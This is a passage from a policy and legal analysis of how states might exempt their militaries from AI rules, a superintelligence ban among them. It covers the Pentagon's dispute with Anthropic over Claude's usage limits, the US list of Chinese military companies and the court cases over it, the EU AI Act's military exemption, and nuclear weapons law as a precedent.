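Some users were reluctant to switch. Toh and Mullins cite a March Reuters report in which military users said that dropping Claude was not so easy. The official who complained to Vincent about slow government systems was paying for Claude at home. Michael, however, said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either, though neither side has published a comparison.

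The Pentagon missed the 180-day deadline, which fell at the start of September. By Michael's own figures, about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved by 10 September.

It is unclear whether the department met his new target, the end of September. In late October Toh and Mullins doubted that the military had stopped using Anthropic's technology, although the reports of difficulty they cite date from March. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities", he replied, nor for supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer suggests that the combat systems no longer use Claude, but he did not say that the department has stopped using it altogether.

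### Mythos during the ban

On 7 April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had briefed senior officials from several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use it.

Ten days later Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials at the White House. Noury reported in Military Times that Trump then told CNBC a deal with Anthropic was "possible". The California ruling cites news reports from about the same time that the White House budget office was preparing agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

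The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit had just left the designation under the 2018 Act in force. Anthropic provided some of its help to national security customers for free, so the NSA may not have needed to make the kind of purchase the designation covers. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it.

Lin took these contacts as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. But officials could also have distrusted the company and still wanted its model, because a rival with similar abilities could find the same flaws in American software. In that case the exclusion was sincere, but the government needed the most capable model too much to exclude it.

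### Who should decide what the military may do

The case for government control starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials answerable to the president and the public. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and on this view a supplier should not add rules of its own.

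The argument also has a practical side. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack might not have time for that. A weapons maker that builds with Claude also has to follow Anthropic's terms, which Michael said in November ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Lin's account names only the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare as ones Anthropic would not give up, so Michael may have been describing restrictions that the company had offered to drop.

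Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He defended the limit on weapons mainly on technical grounds. Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and the developer knows more than its customer about how a model fails.

His objection to mass surveillance was partly about the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not protect people from them. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Finally, the company said giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

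The technical argument would no longer hold if a later model were reliable enough. The legal argument is stronger, but it ends up supporting the government's position, because closing gaps in the law is Congress's job. The remaining argument is that a company is free not to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong. Google used that freedom in 2018 when, after thousands of employees protested, it left Project Maven, the programme that later produced Maven Smart System. Palantir took over the contract and the work continued.

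A refusal like Google's becomes a veto only if nobody else can supply the product. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which undercuts his later claim that the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument for elected control fully justifies buying from someone else. It also partly supports keeping Claude out of weapons contracts, though Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could handle subcontractors. It does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated civilian work.

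### Bills to write the limits into law

If Congress set the limits, the Pentagon would have to follow them whichever company's model it used. Senators have tried three versions.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The department also could not use AI to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. Autonomous weapons could not use lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

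The secretary could waive only the rule on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time. To do so, he would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system made no more errors than trained human operators doing the same job. He would also have to notify Congress within five days.

Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Its central provisions would require approval and testing for dangerous uses of AI: nuclear weapons, support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own systems, autonomous weapons and some analysis of people in the United States. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that testing, legal review and shutdown procedures were in place. Congress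 would normally get 15 days' notice before deployment, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in an emergency.

The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, an annual measure that Congress almost always passes, contained similar limits. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the June draft essentially banned AI from launching nuclear weapons or using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It also banned the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

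None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Slotkin's bill and the Senate draft are both looser on weapons than Anthropic's contract, because they permit autonomous weapons as long as humans exercise "appropriate" judgment. The main rules in all three proposals restrict the purposes for which AI can be used. They would not amount to a ban on superintelligence, because they would not stop the Pentagon from ordering a more capable model or a company from training one.

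### What the state can compel

The government has shown that it can stop buying from a developer and make its contractors stop using the developer's products in their military work. Those measures have not stopped Anthropic from training models or selling them to other customers. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But Lin had blocked the wider boycott since March, so the listing is little evidence of what that boycott would have done. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

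Compulsion is much less tested. The Pentagon might have been able to use an order under the Defense Production Act to obtain a copy of Claude without the contractual limits. But Claude's training would still have affected what it refused to do, and the Pentagon would have needed willing engineers to change that or build a successor. China's security laws impose broad, vague duties to help the state, and a Chinese company would have far less chance of resisting them in court than an American one.

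The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to supply the military on terms it accepted. Even so, moving most of its classified work away from Anthropic took more than six months. A law that banned superintelligence but exempted the military would let the Pentagon have such a system built, but it would not oblige any company to build it. If the only developer capable of the work refused, the government would have no other supplier, and the courts would have to decide whether it could compel that developer.

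## The American list of Chinese military companies

A law that bans companies from an activity but exempts the armed forces must define which companies count as part of the armed forces. The United States has tried to do this for Chinese companies since 1998, when Congress first told the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies". The current law, Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

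The 1998 law mainly covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) says Congress concluded by 2004 that this missed "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization". Congress extended the law to companies linked to the PLA or a government ministry, and to those the defence industry controlled. The 2021 law added companies that take part in military-civil fusion, and Congress widened it again in December 2024.

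### Two ways onto the list

To be listed, a company must do some kind of business, such as manufacturing, exporting or selling services. It must also either have a tie to the Chinese state's military, security or industrial bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base".

The tie can be ownership or control, direct or indirect, or the company can act as the body's agent. Since the 2024 amendment it is enough for a company to be "affiliated with" the body, which the law defines as "in close formal or informal association". The amendment also lengthened the list of bodies. It now includes the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security and three civilian agencies:

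- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT);
- SASAC, which supervises the central government's state-owned companies;
- SASTIND, which coordinates research for the defence industry.

The 2021 text gives eight ways to be a fusion contributor, and a company needs only one. It qualifies if it:

- knowingly receives state or Party assistance through science and technology efforts that began under the military industrial planning apparatus;
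- is affiliated with MIIT, for example through a research partnership;
- receives assistance, operational direction or policy guidance from SASTIND;
- counts as a "defense enterprise" under the Chinese government's own definition;
- resides in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, is affiliated with one, or receives state assistance through one;
- holds a military production licence;
- advertises on a military procurement platform;
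- is any other entity that the defence secretary thinks appropriate.

The 2024 amendment added more criteria for listing, including affiliation with SASAC or the PLA and selection as a "Single Champion", a title the Chinese government gives to leading manufacturers.

Some of these criteria are much stronger evidence of military work than others. A company with a weapons production licence has asked the state for permission to make weapons, while a company in a fusion zone may only have wanted cheap land. The last criterion is limited only by the secretary's judgement.

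### What a listing costs a company

The list began as a "name and shame" tool, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. Congress has since attached penalties to it. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a purchasing contract with a listed company or any entity it controls. The Pentagon also may not hire a firm whose lobbyists also work for a listed company, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy have their own restrictions.

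From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon also cannot buy goods or services that include a listed company's products, unless those products are components. Alibaba is on the list, so a contract for software built on its Qwen model might break this rule, depending on whether the model counts as a component.

None of these penalties stops a listed company from training AI models, supplying the PLA or selling to private American customers. How much a listing hurts a company depends on its customers. WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue in the United States. Within weeks of its listing in June 2026, customers had cancelled contracts or moved work elsewhere, some to protect their federal funding. The drone maker DJI has been on the list since 2022 and says it still leads its market.

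### Xiaomi and the older law

In March 2021, the smartphone maker Xiaomi won the first major challenge to a listing under the predecessor law. That law covered companies "affiliated with" the army or a ministry, and a presidential order barred Americans from investing in the companies the Pentagon named. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award.

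A federal judge in Washington found this insufficient and suspended Xiaomi's listing. The Pentagon dropped the case two months later. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, cites the Xiaomi ruling for the principle that a company does not become military just because its product has both civilian and military uses. But the Hesai opinion points out that the older law never mentioned military-civil fusion, which made the Xiaomi ruling less useful to companies listed under the newer law.

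### Hesai and the meaning of "contributor"

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to map their surroundings in three dimensions, and sells them mainly to makers of self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024 on the single ground that it was affiliated with MIIT. Hesai sued. Government lawyers concluded that they could not win, according to WTTL, a trade newsletter that cited the Financial Times. In October 2024 the Pentagon removed Hesai from the list and immediately relisted it on four grounds.

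Judge Paul Friedman upheld Hesai's new listing in July 2025, and needed only one of the four criteria to do so. Hesai had built or planned development centres in two industrial zones, in Chongqing and Shanghai, where local authorities promoted military-civil fusion. Hesai objected that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same reasoning. Friedman replied that the law covers companies "residing in" such a zone, so an address there is enough to meet that criterion.

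Friedman then had to decide what the words "to the Chinese defense industrial base" add. The Pentagon argued that they add nothing, or at most require a product with some military use. He rejected both readings because almost any product can have a military use, so the phrase would exclude nobody. He also rejected Hesai's argument that a company must supply the military, because China's strategy is meant to draw on companies that are not military suppliers. Under his test, a company contributes if its product or technology has "substantial military application or benefit", even if the Chinese army never buys or uses that company's version.

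The evidence that Hesai met this test was thin. The Pentagon cited a business database entry that did not contain the word "military", and an article that discussed a type of laser but did not mention Hesai. The Pentagon's lawyer said the finding rested mainly on a third source, an article on the website Defense One about lidar's military uses and Hesai's growth. The Pentagon also cited two projects Hesai had carried out with Chinese government agencies that promote fusion.

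Hesai's chief executive swore that the company had never designed its lidar to military specifications. Friedman found that this did not contradict the Pentagon's case, which was about what the technology can do. He wrote that courts must be "extremely deferential" when national security and foreign policy are involved, and he gave extra weight to the Pentagon's expertise in military technology.

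The D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman on procedural grounds in August 2026. Judge Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it, unless there is a specific reason to wait. The court did not rule on Friedman's test, and it left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

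### DJI and the secret reasons

DJI's case depended on whether the company had state support. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the Pentagon claimed that DJI was a state-owned company because three state-owned investors had put in unknown amounts of money. The Pentagon also claimed that DJI met three of the criteria for a fusion contributor: state assistance, affiliation with MIIT and a link to a fusion zone.

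Friedman also upheld DJI's listing, in September 2025. He rejected several of the Pentagon's claims for lack of proof but accepted that DJI received state assistance, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds Pentagon's DJI Listing as a Chinese Military Company*. DJI had argued that it forbids customers to use its drones in combat, but Friedman called that policy "irrelevant" and pointed to modified DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine (Ha, 2025, *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company*). Under this approach, a company cannot avoid the list by forbidding customers to use its products in combat.

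In the appeal, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) agreed about the assistance. A Chinese planning agency with links to the military had named DJI a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636. According to a news article, companies with this title get tax breaks and subsidies. The article did not show that DJI had received any particular payment because of the title, but the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.

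DJI also complained that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell held the same title but were not on the list. The court answered that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before it lists one. The Pentagon can therefore choose among a very large number of companies that meet the same criterion.

But the appeals court reversed Friedman on whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation except the heading. Friedman had not read the classified version, and had relied on the government's legal arguments and other parts of its report. A court may judge an agency only by the reasons the agency itself gave, so the appeals court sent the case back to him. DJI and Hesai were both still on the list after the two rulings, according to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), an interview with their lawyers.

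The appeals judges also did not decide whether contribution is a separate requirement. Both sides agreed that it is, so the judges assumed it. If a later court decides otherwise, a company could count as a fusion contributor because of its address alone, without any finding that its products are useful to an army.

### Where deference stops

WuXi AppTec's case showed that a company can still win if the Pentagon gets its facts wrong. The Pentagon wrote that a fund belonging to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32% of WuXi, but the figure in its sources was the share of the fund invested in WuXi. WuXi put the real holding at about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

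The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had carried out research with universities under SASTIND's supervision and with a PLA hospital. The claim relied on a table of approved drug studies that listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as an outside laboratory. The same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities. The judge wrote that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. On 7 August 2026 he barred the Pentagon from giving effect to the listing while the case continues.

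Companies did best in these cases when they attacked the Pentagon's evidence or procedure. Arguments that the definition covers too many companies have mostly failed, at least under the current law. Friedman even said that nothing in the law's text protects the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies.

### Which AI companies are on it

The Pentagon added 65 entries to the list on 8 June 2026, including Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree, a robot maker that had pledged not to weaponise its products. It had published a very similar list in February but withdrew it about an hour later without explanation. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025.

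The January 2025 list did not include DeepSeek or Zhipu, the two developers whose dealings with the PLA have drawn the most specific accusations from American officials, and WilmerHale does not include either among the June additions. The updated list included Alibaba, even though Reuters had found far fewer PLA tenders for its models than for DeepSeek's.

The Pentagon has to justify the names it lists, but it does not have to explain the ones it leaves out. A company may be left out because it does not operate in the United States, which is a requirement for listing. The ten entries that the Pentagon removed in June failed that requirement, so their removal does not mean that they had stopped working with China's military. American companies run DeepSeek's and Zhipu's published models, but it is unclear whether that alone counts as "indirect" operation in the United States by the developers.

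A listing also applies to the whole company. Alibaba runs online shops and develops Qwen, and the Pentagon's ban on contracts covers both businesses.

### How the Entity List differs

The Pentagon's list mainly limits what the American government buys from a company. Under the Commerce Department's Entity List, sellers inside or outside the United States need a licence to supply a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. For many of these organisations, the department's policy is to refuse licence applications.

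The Entity List also has a different test for inclusion. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, can add an organisation if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. The committee does not have to show that the organisation belongs to an army or contributes to one. It can list universities and research institutes as well as companies.

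Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so a developer can face export restrictions without being designated a "Chinese military company". The Entity List may be the more serious list for an AI developer, because it can cut off the chips needed to train new models. Both lists omit many of the PLA's suppliers. CSET found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers without declared state ownership faced no American sanctions.

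### The same definition applied to OpenAI

Suppose China copied Section 1260H, replaced the Chinese bodies with their nearest American counterparts, and applied it to OpenAI. Most of the criteria can be translated, although some bodies, such as SASAC, have no real American equivalent.

| Criterion | OpenAI's position | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The military owns or controls it | Private investors and a foundation own it | No |
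| "Close formal or informal association" with the military | Its contract lets its engineers work inside military commands | Yes |
| Assistance through a military technology programme | The Pentagon's AI office pays it to build prototypes | Probably |
| Policy guidance from defence technology officials | The Pentagon may brief it on missions, threats and plans for AI | Probably |
| Premises in a fusion zone | It would need a site such as a data centre on a military base | Depends on the site |
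| A military production licence | It supplies software and does not make weapons | Probably not |
| "Substantial military application or benefit" | The military uses its models for planning, logistics and classified work | Yes |

OpenAI would qualify through its close association with the military alone, because the amended law does not also require a company with such a tie to contribute to the defence industry. Google and xAI would almost certainly qualify for the same reason.

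Anthropic would also have met the definition, at least until 2026, because its models ran on classified networks. Its ban on two military uses would not have kept it off such a list, just as DJI's ban on combat use did not keep DJI off the American one. Yet the Pentagon could not make Anthropic give up those limits. The definition can identify companies that work closely with a military, but it does not distinguish the ones the military controls.

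The definition's breadth matters less for a blacklist, because companies try to stay off it and the Pentagon chooses whom to list. It would matter much more if a ban on superintelligence exempted the military and used the same definition to decide which companies counted as part of it. Companies would then want to meet the definition, and even a contract to which the Pentagon had committed very little money, like OpenAI's 2025 agreement, might be enough to qualify them.

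A narrower definition that counted only companies the military owned or controlled would exempt none of the leading American developers, so the Pentagon would have to buy one or build its own. Congress could instead let the defence secretary name the exempt companies individually, but Friedman's rulings suggest that courts would rarely question those choices. The secretary would also be deciding who may build superintelligence while being the customer for it.

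## The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that serve a military purpose, regardless of who builds or uses them. It does not rely on a list of military companies.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, and requires testing, records and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing. A separate chapter sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. The Act calls a supplier a "provider" and an organisation that uses a system a "deployer".

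### What has to be exclusive

Article 2(3) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. A further clause exempts systems that are not supplied in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. For example, if a Pentagon system in Virginia sent an assessment to a headquarters in Germany, the Act would not apply as long as the recipients used it only for military purposes.

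If "exclusively" meant that a product could have no civilian customers, no ordinary chatbot would ever qualify. But the words "in so far" suggest that a single sale or a single use can be exclusively military, even if the product is not. Recital 24 supports this reading. A recital is an explanatory passage before the articles of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, Recital 24 covers three situations:

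- An army uses a civilian system, with or without changes. The Act does not apply to that use.
- A provider sells a system for both military and civilian purposes. The provider must comply with the Act, but the army can still use the system for defence outside the Act.
- Someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily. The Act then applies, and whoever uses the system this way must make sure that it complies.

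### Three easier cases

Suppose a European defence ministry buys a commercial chatbot to summarise intelligence reports. The Act does not cover the ministry's intelligence work, but the developer must still comply because it also sells the chatbot to civilians. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the ministry also uses the chatbot to rank applicants for a cleaning job. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the exemption depends on the purpose, so it may not apply just because the employer is a defence ministry.

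If a developer fine-tunes a version of its model for one army and sells it to nobody else, that system is exclusively military, so neither the developer nor the army has to follow the Act's rules on systems, including its bans. The developer must still meet the Act's ordinary obligations for the base model, which remains on the civilian market.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a third is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sixteen H100 chips that a PLA laboratory requested would take about 16 years to do that much computation, so most military fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold.

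The third case is a military surveillance system that an army lends to the police. The loan brings the system under the Act, and the police have to make it comply. This may be difficult, because the army's contractor had no duty under the Act to document the training data, and the data may be secret. The Act's bans already apply, but its detailed requirements for high-risk police systems start only on 2 December 2027.

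The police might avoid these duties by calling their work national security. The EU's Court of Justice has described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, for example against terrorism, and has distinguished it from fighting crime, even serious crime. But a police unit that investigates both terrorism and serious crime could use the same system for both. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, warns that the difficulty of separating national security from public security will add to legal uncertainty.

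### One model for a bank and an army

The hardest case is a general-purpose model that a company trains once and sells to both a bank and an army. As long as the company sells to both, its duties are fairly clear, because it has put the model on the civilian market and so must follow the chapter on general-purpose models. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. V4-Pro is roughly at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

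Selling the model to the army removes none of these duties. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) likewise concludes that the Act applies to dual-use technologies and exempts only exclusively military systems. The Act therefore exempts the army's use of a shared model but not the model's development.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts military "AI systems" but does not mention models. Two other exemptions in the same article, for scientific research and for work before a product reaches the market, cover "AI systems or AI models". The recitals follow the same pattern. Recital 24, on the military, refers only to systems, while Recital 25, on research, refers to both. This suggests that lawmakers deliberately left models out of the military exemption. On a literal reading, a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it only to a European army still owes the Act's duties on models.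 The application that the army runs on top of the model would be exempt.

There are three arguments against the literal reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added one later and may have failed to update the exemption. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system from the Act but let a civilian regulator supervise the model inside it. The strongest argument is that the first sentence of Article 2(3) is not limited to systems. It says the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" to which they entrust the work. A government could argue that it had entrusted a national security task to the company, and that training the model was part of the task.

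The duties on models also apply only when someone places a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as making it available there for the first time. A company that sells a model to a single ministry has probably done that. A ministry that trains its own model has not sold it, but under Recital 97 a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The ministry would argue that its system is exempt. The duties do not apply to an American company that trains a model for the Pentagon and never offers it in Europe.

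Some military models would fall outside the Act's rules on general-purpose AI because they are too specialised. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks (*Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a protein model that might help people develop biological weapons, seems to fall outside the rules on systemic risk, partly because the Commission's non-binding guidelines narrow the definition further. A model trained only on sonar recordings would probably fall outside too, but superintelligence would not, because it is general by definition.

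Neither the Commission's guidance nor the legal literature appears to settle whether the exemption covers a general-purpose model trained solely for an army. The literal reading, that it covers only systems, fits the text better because both the article and the recitals distinguish "systems" from "systems or models". But a member state would have a serious argument for exemption under the national security sentence, and the Commission has little reason to contest it over documentation duties. A company that trained such a model for a European government would probably treat it as exempt unless a court ruled otherwise.

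### Who would know

The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It relies heavily on developers to report their own models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold. If the company believes that its military model is outside the Act, it will not notify the Commission, which may then never know to check whether the Act applies.

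The Commission can ask model providers for information, but Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A defence ministry could invoke this to keep the contract, the data centre and the model's test results secret.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and strengthened the AI Office. Inspectors may now enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff when they supervise certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Because these powers are for enforcing the Act, they do not extend to systems that the Act exempts. If a company supplies a chatbot to both a bank and an army, an inspector could examine the bank's version but would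 have no clear right to examine the army's.

The same amendments did not change the military exemption in Article 2(3), though they changed paragraphs 2 and 7 of that article, on product safety and data protection, and added a paragraph 13 on overlapping safety rules. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Like the older bans, these concern AI systems, so the exemption for exclusively military or national security use applies to them too. Other laws, including criminal law, may still forbid the conduct.

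### How the exemption grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed adding national security to the exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the draft did not make clear whether a private company that built military AI on its own initiative would be exempt, or whether "military" included peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism.

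The member states answered the first point in December 2022 by proposing to exempt military, defence and national security activities regardless of the kind of entity carrying them out. They also dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament kept the Commission's narrower text. According to Verfassungsblog, the negotiators settled the final exemption in the last stage of their talks. It combines the member states' longer list of purposes with the word "exclusively", although Recital 24 still begins without that word. On the second point, the exemption probably covers peacekeeping, because Recital 24 refers to the EU treaty's chapter on common defence policy, which includes it.

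In a 2024 note on the compromise, the Council of the EU said the last changes brought the text closer to the wording of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act.

### Whether it is a loophole

Critics worry most about technology that starts in a military project and later reaches civilians. Besliu (2026) interviewed several of them for *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the system. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that military data may not meet civilian standards.

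The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That overstates the gap, since Recital 24 deals with systems sold for both purposes. The criticism is stronger for a product that begins as purely military. Its developer can lawfully skip every civilian check during development, and the Act applies only once someone uses the product for another purpose. Checks at that stage can still stop the police from using a bad surveillance system, but they would be of little use for a superintelligent system if the danger came from building it.

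The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, shows how hard it would be to track an AI system from military to civilian use. Besliu describes an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, involving the German company Hensoldt, and a €13.5 million project on military cyber defence led by Spain's Indra. Both companies also develop AI with civilian uses. No EU institution has the authority to track the resulting systems once the projects end, though Besliu found no case in which one had reached civilians without the required checks.

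Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is still governed, because procurement, certification and operational standards are mandatory in practice. Tests under such standards can show whether a system works reliably for the army, but they are less likely to cover how it would affect people the police later monitor with it. Gambula also said the EU could not copy the Pentagon's central oversight, because member states are sovereign in this field.

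The legal basis for the exemption is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 of the AI Act cites it for both defence and national security, and adds that international law is the better framework for rules on lethal force. The treaty clearly limits what the EU can tell an intelligence agency to do, but it is a weaker reason for exempting a company that sells to the agency.

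The Court of Justice took up a similar question in October 2020 in *Privacy International*, a case about British intelligence agencies obtaining bulk communications data from telephone and internet companies. The court held that a state cannot escape EU law just by citing national security when it requires private companies to process data. That ruling does not cover measures a state carries out itself without imposing duties on companies. The AI Act's exemption ignores this distinction between state and private actors. *The AI Act National Security Exception* concludes that the exemption conflicts with the court's earlier case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. But that case law concerned other EU statutes, and lawmakers may choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. The exemption for private suppliers therefore looks like a political choice that the treaties permitted but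 did not require.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention excludes all "matters relating to national defence" because the organisation's 1949 founding statute places defence outside its remit.

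The convention's exclusion for national security is narrower. A country does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The AI Act's exemption has no such condition.

The convention's defence exclusion is also broader than the AI Act's, because it has no "exclusively" test and is not limited to finished systems. It is unclear how far a shared model "relates to" defence. But a government could place a contractor's whole military project, including the model's training, outside the convention without having to show that the model had no civilian use.

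## How nuclear weapons law forbids private parties and permits the state

American law has barred private parties from making nuclear weapons since 1946, while the government has built tens of thousands of them. A country that banned superintelligence but exempted its military would copy this arrangement. Nuclear law also restricts the armed forces, however, so their exemption is only partial.

### From state monopoly to licensed reactors

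During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with the help of private contractors. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the project's plants, weapons and technical information to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. Anyone who already owned some had to give it up and was compensated. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. That exception is much like a FLOP threshold, because it depends on what a facility can produce rather than on what its owner intends.

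Congress controlled knowledge as well. It revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, again with compensation. It restricted all data on making weapons, no matter who had produced it, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe.

These rules left almost no room for a civilian nuclear industry. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let companies run reactors under licence, but the government still had to own the nuclear material. Congress removed that condition in 1964, according to notes in the U.S. Code. It later abolished the Commission and transferred its functions to other agencies. The Department of Energy now handles the weapons work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors.

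### What the law forbids and what it permits

Under section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody may knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, or make, transfer, acquire, receive, possess, import, export or use one. The ban applies to Americans abroad as well as to people in the United States.

Section 2121 contains the exception for the state. The Commission's successor may research and produce atomic weapons, but it may produce them only with the president's express consent and direction, which it must obtain at least once a year. The president can order it to deliver weapons to the Pentagon, or authorise the Pentagon to make or acquire them itself. That authorisation doesn't allow the Pentagon to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, except incidentally while running military reactors.

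The Act defines "person" to include every government agency except the Commission, so the ban applies to the Pentagon until the president acts under section 2121. Congress exempted one civilian agency and had it supply the military, which is much narrower than exempting any ministry and its contractors.

Section 2272 sets very different penalties for nuclear weapons and for unlicensed civilian activity:

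| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Running a reactor or production plant without a licence | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both |
| The same, with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Up to life in prison |
| Making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, or trying to | 25 years to life, and a fine of up to $2 million |
| Using a weapon, or possessing one and threatening to use it | 30 years to life, and a fine of up to $2 million |
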